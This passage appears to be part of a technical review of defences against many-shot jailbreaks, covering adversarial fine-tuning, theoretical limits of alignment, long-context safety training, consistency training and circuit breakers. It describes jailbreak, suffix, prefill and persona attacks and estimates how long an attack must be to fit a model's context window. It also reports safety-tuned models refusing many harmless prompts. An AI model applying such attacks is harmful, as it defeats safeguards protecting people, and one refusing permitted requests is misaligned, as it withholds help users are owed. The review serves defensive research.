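Ackerman and Panickssery stopped at 48 examples because they thought Llama 3.1 8B had a context window of 8,192 tokens, which is the size of the original Llama 3 8B's window. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, and its *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) both list 128,000 tokens. At the paper's rate of 125 tokens per example, that window holds about 1,000 examples, roughly twenty times as many as the longest test.

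This changes the meaning of the paper's projection. The researchers estimated that jailbreaks would return at about 2⁸, or 256, examples. That would take 32,000 tokens, which is a quarter of the model's window, not four times the window as they wrote.

The estimate is also very uncertain. On the first set of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model's line starts at 0.10 on the logarithmic scale and falls by 0.011 ± 0.002 each time the number of examples doubles. The researchers place the start of jailbreaks at an NLL of about 1.0, which is zero on that scale, so dividing 0.10 by the slope gives the number of doublings needed to reach that point.

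| Fall per doubling | Doublings | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 7.7 | about 200 | about 26,000 |
| 0.011 | 9.1 | about 550 | about 68,000 |
| 0.009 | 11.1 | about 2,200 | about 277,000 |

The model's actual context window falls inside this range. The attack fits in the window if the true slope is steeper than about 0.010 per doubling, but not if it is flatter.

The threshold is also uncertain, and because the line is so shallow, an error of less than 3% is enough to double or halve the estimated number of examples. The researchers interpolated the threshold partly from the untuned model's score of about 94% with four examples, which they treated as a sign that jailbreaks had begun. But that model scored 92% to 95% with no examples. The true threshold may be lower, in which case the attack would need to be longer. It may also differ between the untuned and fine-tuned models.

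The low starting point matters as much as the slope. If the line had the same slope but started at an NLL of 2, it would not reach 1 until well past a hundred million examples. A method that also raised the intercept would therefore gain far more from this flat slope than Llama did.

This assumes that the line stays straight. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that it might steepen in longer prompts, but they consider this less likely because Anthropic saw no such change with hundreds of examples. But Anthropic's models had not gone through this training, and a slope that training flattened could steepen again in prompts longer than those the model was trained on. Kim and colleagues' finding that prompt length matters most makes this a real concern. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that if the protection did weaken, fine-tuning on longer attacks might be enough to restore it.

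## Training on short prompts and testing on long ones

A defence that works at one prompt length may fail at a longer one, and the fine-tuned Llama was tested with at most 48 examples. Two theoretical papers reach conclusions that seem to conflict, but both can be right because they concern different attacks and make different assumptions. One concludes that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has not completely removed. The other concludes that training on short attacks protects against much longer ones.

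### Why a long enough prompt might always work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₊ is a well-behaved source, P₋ is an ill-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before the model sees a prompt. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt changes the weights. If the ill-behaved source was far more likely than the well-behaved one to have written the prompt, the model's next sentence will almost certainly come from the ill-behaved source. The same reasoning underlies the log-odds formula described earlier, where examples count as evidence.

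The argument depends on three assumptions. First, α is greater than zero. Second, after every possible prompt, the ill-behaved source's average score, on a scale from −1 to +1, is no higher than some negative number γ. Third, the two sources remain distinguishable. However long the prompt already is, each further sentence from the ill-behaved source is on average more probable under that source than under the other, by at least β on a logarithmic scale.

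Wolf and colleagues then prove that some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, and that this prompt needs no more than

(1/β)·(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making the behaviour rarer lengthens the guaranteed attack only slightly. With β = 5, training that cut α by a factor of a million would add fewer than three sentences to it.

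For Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of two to seven sentences. When they prompted Llama 2 13B chat with disagreeable statements, its behaviour changed after about three, close to their prediction. Because they could not separate the model into its well-behaved and ill-behaved sources, they used a copy tuned to show the opposite trait in place of the ill-behaved one. Disagreeable opinions are also much easier to elicit than dangerous instructions, which took dozens or hundreds of examples in Anthropic's attacks.

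The abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, within the limits of the framework. Those limits matter because a non-zero probability doesn't guarantee that a prompt can make the behaviour more likely. For example, if a model gives a harmful answer one time in a million after every prompt, no prompt can raise that probability.

### The assumption a defence would have to break

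There is no obvious way to train α to exactly zero. Reducing distinguishability is a better target, because a longer prompt helps the attacker only if each new sentence adds evidence.

Wolf and colleagues show that their argument still holds if the evidence from the nth sentence falls in proportion to 1/n^η, with η below 1. The total evidence then grows without limit, roughly as n^(1−η), so the attacker just needs a longer prompt. If the evidence per sentence falls as 1/n, the total still grows, but only with the logarithm of n. The total has a ceiling only if the evidence per sentence falls faster than 1/n, and then a small enough α can prevent the attack at any prompt length. This ceiling has the same effect as a high floor K in the power law.

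Fine-tuning on long attacks might produce such a ceiling. After a model has trained on many harmful dialogues that end in a refusal, a run of harmful answers no longer reliably predicts another. The nearly flat slopes of the fine-tuned Llama fit this explanation, although 48 examples are too few to tell whether the evidence has a ceiling or only grows slowly.

Ordinary safety training may do the opposite. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, and therefore easier to bring out with a prompt.

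The proof also allows prompts of any length, so a short context window could still protect a model with a small α. The proof covers only what the model writes, so it doesn't apply to a system that can withhold every answer. It does apply to a system that generates several answers and returns the best one, because even the best may be harmful. The guaranteed attack then only needs to be slightly longer.

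### How training length should grow with attack length

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial suffixes in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*. These suffixes are strings of tokens, often meaningless to a person, that an optimisation procedure finds and adds to a harmful request. Generating long suffixes during training takes a lot of computation, so the researchers asked how short the training suffixes could be.

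Their theory uses a transformer with one attention layer and none of the usual non-linear steps. Its prompt contains N solved examples, each a list of d numbers with a label. The same hidden linear rule produces all the labels, and the model has to label a new list. An attacker adds M more examples and shifts the numbers in each by up to a fixed distance, without changing the labels.

M_train is the number of shifted examples in each training prompt, and M_test is the number in the attack. Leaving out constant factors, the model's squared error under attack is at most

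d + d²/N + N²·M_test²/M_train⁴

The last term equals N²·(√M_test / M_train)⁴, so the training length M_train and the attack length M_test affect it only through the ratio √M_test / M_train. To keep that ratio fixed, the training length needs to grow only as the square root of the attack length. If training on 20 shifted examples is enough to resist an attack with 120, then training on 200 should be enough to resist one with 12,000.

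This is a rule for lengthening the training as attacks get longer. It doesn't guarantee that one training length covers every attack, because if M_train stays fixed, doubling the attack's length quadruples the last term. The result also covers only attacks no longer than some fixed multiple of the N clean examples. This condition fits a short suffix after a request better than a many-shot jailbreak, where the attack is nearly the whole prompt.

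The solution that Fu and colleagues derive for the trained model also implies that adversarial training weakens ordinary in-context learning, which is the trade-off that Anthropic's team feared. Suppose there are 100 clean examples of ten independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, and the attacker can shift each example by up to √10. Without adversarial training, the model's answers on a clean prompt average about 90% of the correct value. After training with 10 shifted examples they average 52%, and after training with 20 they average 26%. The model becomes robust by relying less on all examples, because it is too simple to discount only the suspicious ones. A real transformer can treat different parts of a prompt differently, so it could lose much less of its ability to learn from examples.

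### Tests with suffixes of up to 120 tokens

Fu and colleagues then trained five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. Of every 64 training prompts, 8 were attacks and 56 were ordinary instructions. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, sampled ten responses to each, and counted an attack as successful if any of the ten was harmful.

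When the test used the same attack method as the training, the attack's success rate rose with √M_test / M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. With four other suffix attacks, the relationship was often weak or absent. For two of them, this was mostly because training had cut the success rate to almost zero.

Results for a larger model, Vicuna-13B, show the effect of training length most clearly.

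| Suffix in the attack | No adversarial training | Trained on 5 tokens | Trained on 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 92% | 11% | 12% |
| 20 tokens | 99% | 30% | 11% |
| 60 tokens | 98% | 55% | 6% |
| 120 tokens | 98% | 68% | 7% |

Training on 5-token suffixes produced good resistance to attacks of that length, but the resistance faded on longer ones. With 20-token suffixes, it showed no sign of fading at six times the training length, so some resistance carries over to longer attacks if the training attacks are long enough. Using 20-token suffixes instead of 50-token ones shortened training moderately, from 18 to 20 hours to about 12 to 14 hours for the five smaller models.

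The models became less useful after training, as measured by AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares two models' answers to ordinary instructions. The trained models still won close to half of the comparisons or more, but these were against Davinci003, an old OpenAI model and a weak baseline. AlpacaEval also doesn't test learning from examples, which the theory predicts will get worse.

### Why many meaningful examples may behave differently

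The longest suffix in these tests is shorter than a single example in a many-shot jailbreak, assuming the earlier figure of 125 tokens per example.

The ratio also fails to predict Anthropic's result if it is calculated with shots instead of tokens. Training on up to 10 shots and testing on 30 gives √30 / 10, or about 0.55, the same value as training on 20 tokens and testing on 120. Vicuna-13B resisted the suffixes at that ratio, while Anthropic's models were still losing resistance with every added example. This doesn't refute the bound, because a shot is not a token and the two teams measured different things, but it suggests that developers can't use the bound to decide how many shots to train on.

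Adversarial suffixes and harmful examples probably work differently. A longer suffix gives the optimisation procedure more freedom to find a string that disrupts the refusal. A model can learn to ignore such strings without losing much usefulness, since users rarely need it to follow gibberish. Harmful examples influence the model through their meaning, so learning to ignore them could weaken its in-context learning.

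Fu and colleagues found that suffix training worked better against some short attacks than others. They tested PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language. Suffix training lowered PAIR's success rate from 84% to between 42% and 55% on Vicuna-7B, and from 71% to between 17% and 26% on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on longer suffixes did not consistently lower it further. The success rate of a role-playing attack fell to 0% on both models after training on 20-token suffixes. Training against gibberish can therefore also protect against meaningful text, but how much depends on the attack, and neither of these attacks relies on a long run of examples.

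### Safety training on long documents

A more direct approach is to train on long prompts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LongSafety*, built a training set of 17,000 prompts with safe responses, averaging 40,900 tokens. In some prompts only the question is harmful; in others, part or all of the surrounding text is. They fine-tuned six open models on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, then tested them on about 1,000 multiple-choice questions with long contexts. The table gives the percentage of safe choices before and after training, at two settings for the maximum context length.

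| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 → 50.6 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 43.7 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4 → 66.5 | 49.6 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 | 37.3 → 45.5 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 40.9 → 47.2 | 40.4 → 46.0 |
| InternLM3 8B | 48.4 → 56.3 | 49.2 → 56.7 |

Five of the six models kept most or all of their gain at the longer setting. The gain for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Ackerman and Panickssery used, shrank from 7.4 points to 1.4, which could be chance. But the test questions average only 41,900 tokens, so many of them may simply have been left uncut at the longer setting. The results are therefore weaker evidence about 128,000-token prompts than they appear to be in the table.

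The remaining failure rates are high. All six models improved by 5 to 17 points when the whole context was harmful, which is the case closest to a many-shot jailbreak, but the best model still chose a safe answer only 71% of the time. Picking the safe option from a list is also probably easier than writing a safe answer.

Huang and colleagues also tested how much of the gain required long training prompts. They made a second version of the data with the same questions and answers but without the long contexts, and mixed each version with ordinary long-document tasks.

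| Training data, with ordinary long tasks added | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| General short safety data (two sets) | 44.7 and 46.4 | 52.3 and 50.8 |
| LongSafety without the long contexts | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| LongSafety | 54.5 | 63.7 |

The short version of the safety training produced a little over 60% of the full gain in both models, so most of what the models learned carried over from short prompts to long ones. The researchers conclude that short safety training and long ordinary training don't combine to produce long-context safety, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Two general collections of short safety data did much worse, so the choice of questions and answers mattered at least as much as their length.

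The models kept most of their general abilities. MMLU scores changed by at most about half a point, and scores on LongBench, a test of long-document tasks, rose for all six models. On a harder version of LongBench, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 30.4 to 28.8 while the others improved. The LongBench tests are better evidence about long prompts than MMLU alone, but they don't isolate the ability to learn a new task from examples.

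They don't measure over-refusal either, and safety tuning can increase it substantially. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) includes two safety-tuned versions of a small reasoning model. Both were fully safe when the harmful request appeared explicitly in the context, but less reliably so when they had to piece it together from fragments. They also refused 36% and 41% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

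### Length as a separate cause of failure

All of this assumes that a longer attack is stronger because it contains more harmful material. Kim and colleagues challenge that assumption with their finding that length matters most, which held when they varied the number of examples within a fixed length. Harmless exchanges weakened safety behaviour about as much as harmful ones, and weakened it more in some Llama models.

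Before Llama 3.1 8B's instruction training, harmful examples weakened its refusals more than harmless ones did, as expected. Afterwards, it resisted harmful examples better than before and harmless ones worse. If other models show the same pattern, developers may have taught models to recognise harmful examples without making their refusals reliable in long prompts. But most of these experiments also used an instruction designed to weaken refusals, and models mostly resisted when the instruction was harmless. The results therefore better support the claim that length strengthens another attack than the claim that length alone is enough to overcome refusals.

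*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested the effect of length without such an instruction. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) were given harmful and harmless tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, or by half according to the main text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

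Grok 4 Fast refused less, but it also became unable to complete harmless tasks, so it was hardly more dangerous. GPT-4.1-nano refused more, but its success on harmless tasks fell by half, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused many of the new refusals. Refusal rates on very long prompts therefore need to be read alongside the model's performance on harmless tasks of the same length.

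The proportion of harmful text matters too, at least for classifiers. *LongGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. When harmless text surrounded a harmful passage, the share of unsafe inputs the classifiers caught fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When the harmful passage was repeated to fill the same space, the share fell only from about 85% to 67%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution. Harmful examples fill nearly all of a many-shot jailbreak, so only the smaller loss of about 18 points would apply to it.

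A test of a many-shot defence should therefore include a control prompt of the same length that contains harmless text and ends with the same request. If the model fails on both prompts, more training against harmful examples may not help, and the developer has to make refusals work in long prompts generally. If it fails only on the attack, the harmful examples are the cause. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned Llama would be a good model to test this way, because it is projected to fail at prompt lengths far beyond those it was trained on.

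## Training the model to answer as if the added context were absent

Consistency training changes a model's weights so that it responds to a request surrounded by misleading text as it would respond to the request alone. It trains the model using a comparison that can also show why a model fails, between its behaviour with and without the added text. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used this approach in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, building on a method that Chua and colleagues had introduced to reduce biased reasoning.

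This aim fits the many-shot problem well because, in the log-odds formula given earlier, harmful examples would add no evidence for a perfectly consistent model, so their number would not matter. But such a model would also ignore a user's helpful examples, since they are added text too.

### From a clean prompt to a training pair

Each pair starts with a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", and the model's own answer to it, "4". The researchers then make a wrapped prompt by adding a misleading cue to the same question. In an example from a post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues add a claim that a math expert usually answers 5. They train the model to give its original answer, 4, to the wrapped prompt. This example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe.

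For jailbreaks, the clean prompt was a plainly harmful request and the target was the model's refusal. The wrappers included role-play, text added before or after the request, and long lists of permitted requests with the harmful one hidden among them. The researchers kept a pair only if the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model.

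Because the model writes its own targets, they match its current abilities and the developer's current rules. Outdated targets can make a model much less capable. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered its MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training it on its own answers lowered the score to 89.1%.

The method also assumes that the model answers the clean prompt well. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested cases where this assumption fails, using models they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. In models that already agreed with users' wrong answers, the two methods used at DeepMind raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points. The assumption usually holds for many-shot jailbreaks, since an attacker needs the examples only when the model refuses the request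 without them.

### Matching the answer

The simpler version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If y is the original model's answer to the clean prompt, the loss for one pair is

L = −log p(y | wrapped prompt)

where p is the probability under the weights being trained. If the researchers sampled many answers to each clean prompt, the average loss would be

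H + KL(original model on the clean prompt ‖ trained model on the wrapped prompt)

H measures how varied the original model's answers are, and training can't change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the wrapper doesn't change the distribution of answers. Irpan and colleagues used one answer per clean prompt and a single pass through the data, so training moves the model toward this minimum but may not reach it.

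### Matching the activations

Activation consistency training (ACT) compares what happens inside the model before it starts to answer. It uses the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The loss is

L = average over layers l and tokens t of ‖h(l, t, wrapped) − h₀(l, t, clean)‖²

Here h is the list of numbers in the model being trained and h₀ is the list in the original model, which stays fixed as the target. The model never sees a sample refusal during this training. (Circuit breakers, which the next section covers, also alter activations, but not by copying them from a clean prompt.)

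The two prompts have different lengths, so the researchers compared only the tokens that both share at the end. In the arithmetic example, those are the tokens of "What is 2+2?". If a wrapper adds text after the request, there may be almost nothing left to compare. Trying to match every token position made the training unstable.

Before training, the team tested whether copying activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on wrapped questions but replaced its activations with those from the clean versions. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%. The model could still read the misleading text while writing its answer, which may have caused some of the remaining errors.

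BCT and ACT change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, while ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. Using both on Gemini 2.5 Flash worked about as well as BCT alone.

### Fewer jailbreaks, but more refusals

Irpan and colleagues trained four open Gemma models and the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's extended reasoning switched off. They updated only the attention layers' weights. They tested the models on kinds of jailbreak both seen and not seen in training, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. For one test, they added jailbreaks to the unambiguously harmful requests in ClearHarm. The WildguardTest prompts are jailbreak attempts that people had labelled. The table gives attack success rates.

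| Model | ClearHarm: untrained | BCT | ACT | WildguardTest: untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54% | 2% | 17% | 39% | 17% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 4% | 14% | 44% | 17% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89% | 34% | 72% | 51% | 20% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 11% | 56% | 56% | 18% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 3% | 52% | 47% | 8% | 24% |

BCT was better than ACT on every model and both tests, but it also made the models answer fewer harmless requests. The tests for this were XSTest and a set of harmless WildJailbreak prompts written in the style of a jailbreak.

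| Model | XSTest: untrained | BCT | ACT | WildJailbreak: untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 67% | 70% | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74% | 72% | 76% | 93% | 91% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 86% | 90% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 93% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 78% | 81% | 98% | 73% | 95% |

The tests contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so most of these changes could be chance, but the 25-point fall for Gemini after BCT is too large for that. Irpan and colleagues describe the effect on instruction following as small, which is true of the Gemma models but hardly of Gemini. They note that some other training settings reduced helpfulness less but also gave less protection. They also left out the harmless requests resembling harmful ones that developers normally add to safety training, and expect adding them would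 reduce the refusals.

The effect on general knowledge is less clear. After jailbreak training with BCT, Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU. The paper compares this score only with that of a model trained on older answers, which scored 84.9%. But the untrained Gemini scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiments, so if the team ran the test the same way both times, BCT lowered its score by about five points. The two Gemma 3 models show no such drop.

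A later attempt to use BCT against jailbreaks failed. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained five open models, and the average attack success rate on ClearHarm went from 35% to 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, which both teams used, it went from 49% to 51%, whereas in DeepMind's study it fell from 76% to 11%. The later study had much less training data, because only 65 to 175 harmful requests per model passed the filter, and it trained small add-on matrices instead of the attention weights. Either difference could explain the failure.

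### What it might do against many-shot attacks

Irpan and colleagues did not test many-shot jailbreaks or report results by prompt length. The wrapper most similar to these jailbreaks was the long list of permitted requests, but it contains no examples of an assistant giving harmful answers.

BCT would be easy to apply to this problem. The clean prompt would be the harmful request, the wrapped prompt would put many harmful examples before it, and the target would be the model's refusal. But the source of the refusals is nearly the only difference between this and the adversarial fine-tuning described in earlier sections. That training left the slope unchanged in Anthropic's models and flattened it in Llama 3.1 8B, and it isn't obvious that having the model write its own refusals would affect which of these happens.

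ACT would be more of a departure. As harmful examples accumulate, the activations of the final question drift away from the region where the model refuses, as described earlier. The ACT loss would penalise this drift directly, because the clean and wrapped prompts share the final question. But it wouldn't stop the model from attending to the harmful examples again as it generates its answer, and ACT was the weaker method on the jailbreaks that the team did test.

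Gautam and colleagues found a related gap in ACT. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Those words come after the prompt, and a language model's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the attack doesn't change the prompt's activations and ACT has nothing to correct. A version of BCT that compared predictions along the attacker's text reduced the extra compliance caused by these attacks to zero in both models tested.

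### When the added context is harmless

The jailbreak training at DeepMind contained no pairs in which the added context should change the answer, because the filter kept only wrappers that led the model to do something wrong. A model that ignored all context would fail on such pairs. Without them, a model could learn to disregard only this kind of harmful text, or surrounding text more generally. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might "mis-generalize by ignoring too much information" and that their tests were not exhaustive.

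The closest evidence comes from a persona experiment by Gautam and colleagues. They put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in a prompt, each harmless by itself, that together described a well-known figure. They then asked the model its name, what it was known for, and two questions about power. They used 24 harmful figures and 20 harmless ones, such as Ada Lovelace and Mozart.

The training data mixed 200 pairs, all about Hitler, with 200 ordinary instructions. In each pair, the target was the model's answer without the biography. The table gives the results with 32 facts. The safety score is a judge's rating, from 0 to 100, of the answers about power.

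| Training | Adopts harmful persona | Safety score, harmful | Adopts harmless persona | Safety score, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |
| Matching attention patterns | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| Matching feed-forward activations | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |

BCT removed every persona, including harmless ones, even though its training data covered only one harmful figure. Training on Gandhi instead gave the same result. A model that ignored all biographical context would also get perfect safety scores on harmless personas, yet Gautam and colleagues count BCT's perfect scores there as a sign that it remained selective. None of the methods suppressed harmful personas while preserving harmless ones.

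A many-shot defence has to avoid this kind of over-generalization, since users also demonstrate roles and styles through sample exchanges. But none of these prompts included a request to play a role, so it was reasonable for the model to stay in its usual character.

The experiment also has a serious weakness, because all four test questions were among the 19 used in training. The model may have learned fixed answers to "What is your name?" and the other three, and might still have used the biography to answer a new question. The description of the set-up also contains errors. The main text names Gemma 3 27B but the appendix names Gemma 2 27B, and the researchers say they drew up to 32 facts without repeats from a set of only 16.

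Another of their results suggests that the model doesn't learn to ignore context everywhere. They used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers, then tested it with facts about five harmful figures. The training raised its average safety score from 53 to 63 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 78 to 48 when the same facts came after. It is impossible to tell from the paper whether the training made the model safer on plain harmful requests, because a change from 49% to 87% is reported as a rise in attack success in one place and as a rise in refusals in another.

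Gautam and colleagues report that scores on mathematics, common sense and factual accuracy hardly changed, but none of those tests depends on learning from examples, so they don't show whether the models kept that ability. Each Gemma model's average score is also identical to three decimal places before and after every kind of training. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, and the team may have tested the untrained weights by mistake.

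### Reversing the labels

The flipped-label test measures whether a model will follow examples that contradict what it already knows. An evaluator takes a familiar task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and reverses the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews are marked "negative". The model then labels a new review, and its answer counts as correct if it follows the reversed rule.

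Suppose a model gets 90% of reviews right with normal labels. With reversed labels, it would score about 90% if it followed the examples and about 10% if it ignored them. A score of 50% is ambiguous, because the model could be guessing or following the examples half the time. The test is much harder than the parity task used on the fine-tuned Llama.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave this test to several families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Small models ignored the reversed labels, while large ones could override what they had learned in training and follow them. They also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", so that a model could do the task only by learning from the examples. They concluded that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, had strengthened models'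 use of prior knowledge more than their ability to learn new labels, though it had improved both.

With reversed labels, those two effects work against each other. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction-tuned models scored well below chance, which means they mostly kept to the usual labels. Further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels brought them back to chance or slightly above, even though it included no reversed labels. So fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to follow examples.

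A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model learns less from each example, because stronger prior knowledge also lowers the starting point in the log-odds formula. Distinguishing these two causes requires plotting scores across many shot counts, as it does for jailbreaks.

More recent results on reversed labels are mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), about 52% of small models' answers on two sets of film reviews matched the reversed labels, which is close to chance. The paper also reports that the models never truly overrode their priors, but it counts an override only when an answer matches both the correct label and its opposite, which is impossible. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that examples alone worked very poorly on a reversed navigation task, while fine-tuning on the task helped a great deal. By contrast, every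 model in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) learned reversed labels from examples on tasks such as recognising hate speech. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the task, so a single reversed-label score is weak evidence about a defence.

### What ordinary instruction tuning does to learning from context

The broadest recent measurement, in *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), compares original models with their instruction-tuned versions. The paper distinguishes two uses of examples and tests both in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some examples only bring out something the model can already do, while others contain new information that should change its answer. For instance, the model may have to predict a person's next opinion from their previous ones.

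| Effect of instruction tuning on accuracy | Examples with new information | Examples that bring out existing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly worse | 35 | 2 |
| No significant difference | 33 | 13 |
| Significantly better | 7 | 8 |
| All comparisons | 76 | 24 |

Almost all the damage was in the first column. A defence tested only on examples of the second kind, as in most few-shot benchmarks, could therefore look harmless while making the model worse at adapting to its user. (The published counts in each column add up to one less than the total.)

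The instruction-tuned models had gone through safety training alongside other tuning, so we can't tell from these results how much of the loss came from the safety training. Sorensen and colleagues also limited prompts to 1,024 tokens, and the tuned models might have caught up with more examples.

Other work suggests a reason for the loss. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Goyal and colleagues showed in 2024 that models rely more on stored knowledge after fine-tuning on questions they could already answer without the supplied text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few instructions in three common training sets depended on the supplied context, and suggests that models learn from this to give the user's text less weight. Adding a special token to the instructions that did depend on context helped models use the context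 when the token was present.

Consistency training could make this problem worse, because its targets are all answers the model gave without the added text. If the mechanism Goyal and colleagues described applies here, a lot of this training would make the model use context less in general, unless the developer mixed in tasks that require context. Ackerman and Panickssery's number sequences served that purpose. But too much training on such tasks can hurt the model in other ways. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that depended on the supplied text made its answers more faithful to that text but lowered its instruction-following score by 38%.

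No published work seems to test a model on flipped labels before and after consistency training. Irpan and colleagues measured refusals and multiple-choice knowledge, and the persona experiment covered four questions the model had trained on. A direct test would be to train one model on many-shot attacks with BCT and another with ACT, then plot their performance on flipped labels from a few shots to several hundred. The examples should be written as user-assistant dialogues, as they are in the attacks.

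## Circuit breakers: disrupting the internal states behind harmful answers

Adversarial fine-tuning and consistency training both use attack prompts, so they rely on the model generalizing to attacks it has not seen. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this reliance in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their training data contains harmful answers but no jailbreaks. Training changes the model so that harmful text disrupts its activations, and the model then refuses or writes gibberish instead of finishing the answer. The researchers call this method circuit breaking and its main version representation rerouting.

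### Why the method targets answers instead of attacks

Refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins. Zou and colleagues argue that the model can still produce the harmful answer, so an attacker only needs to get past the refusal. One way to do this is a prefill attack, which starts the model's reply with a phrase of agreement. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 85% of harmful requests under this attack, compared with 12% when asked directly.

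Adversarial training covers the attacks a developer knows about, but attackers can keep inventing new ones. The set of answers a developer wants to prevent is easier to define. Zou and colleagues assume that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on which attack produced it. If so, disrupting those activations should stop every attack, including a many-shot jailbreak. Evidence from gradual conversations, discussed below, suggests the assumption is only partly right.

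### The two losses and the training data

The training uses two sets of text. For the circuit breaker set, the researchers had a model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers to them, then removed any that closely matched the test requests. The retain set, which the model should continue to process normally, consists of ordinary conversations and the prompts from XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark.

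Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so its training data needed two changes. The researchers added refusals to the retain set so that training wouldn't damage the model's existing refusal behavior. They also deleted the request from some harmful examples, leaving only the answer, so that the text would produce the activations of a model that had already failed to refuse.

Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations on a text x, and h(x) those of the model in training. On harmful text, the loss is

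L_reroute = max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x)))

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The loss therefore pushes the activations away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it, and no further. It doesn't specify a new direction, which may be why the model so often produces gibberish. On harmless text, the loss is the distance between the new activations and the old ones:

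L_retain = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖

Activation consistency training also penalises the distance between activations, but does so to make the model's activations on an attack prompt resemble those on a clean one. Circuit breakers use the penalty only to keep activations on harmless text close to their original values.

The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T)·L_reroute + α(t/2T)·L_retain

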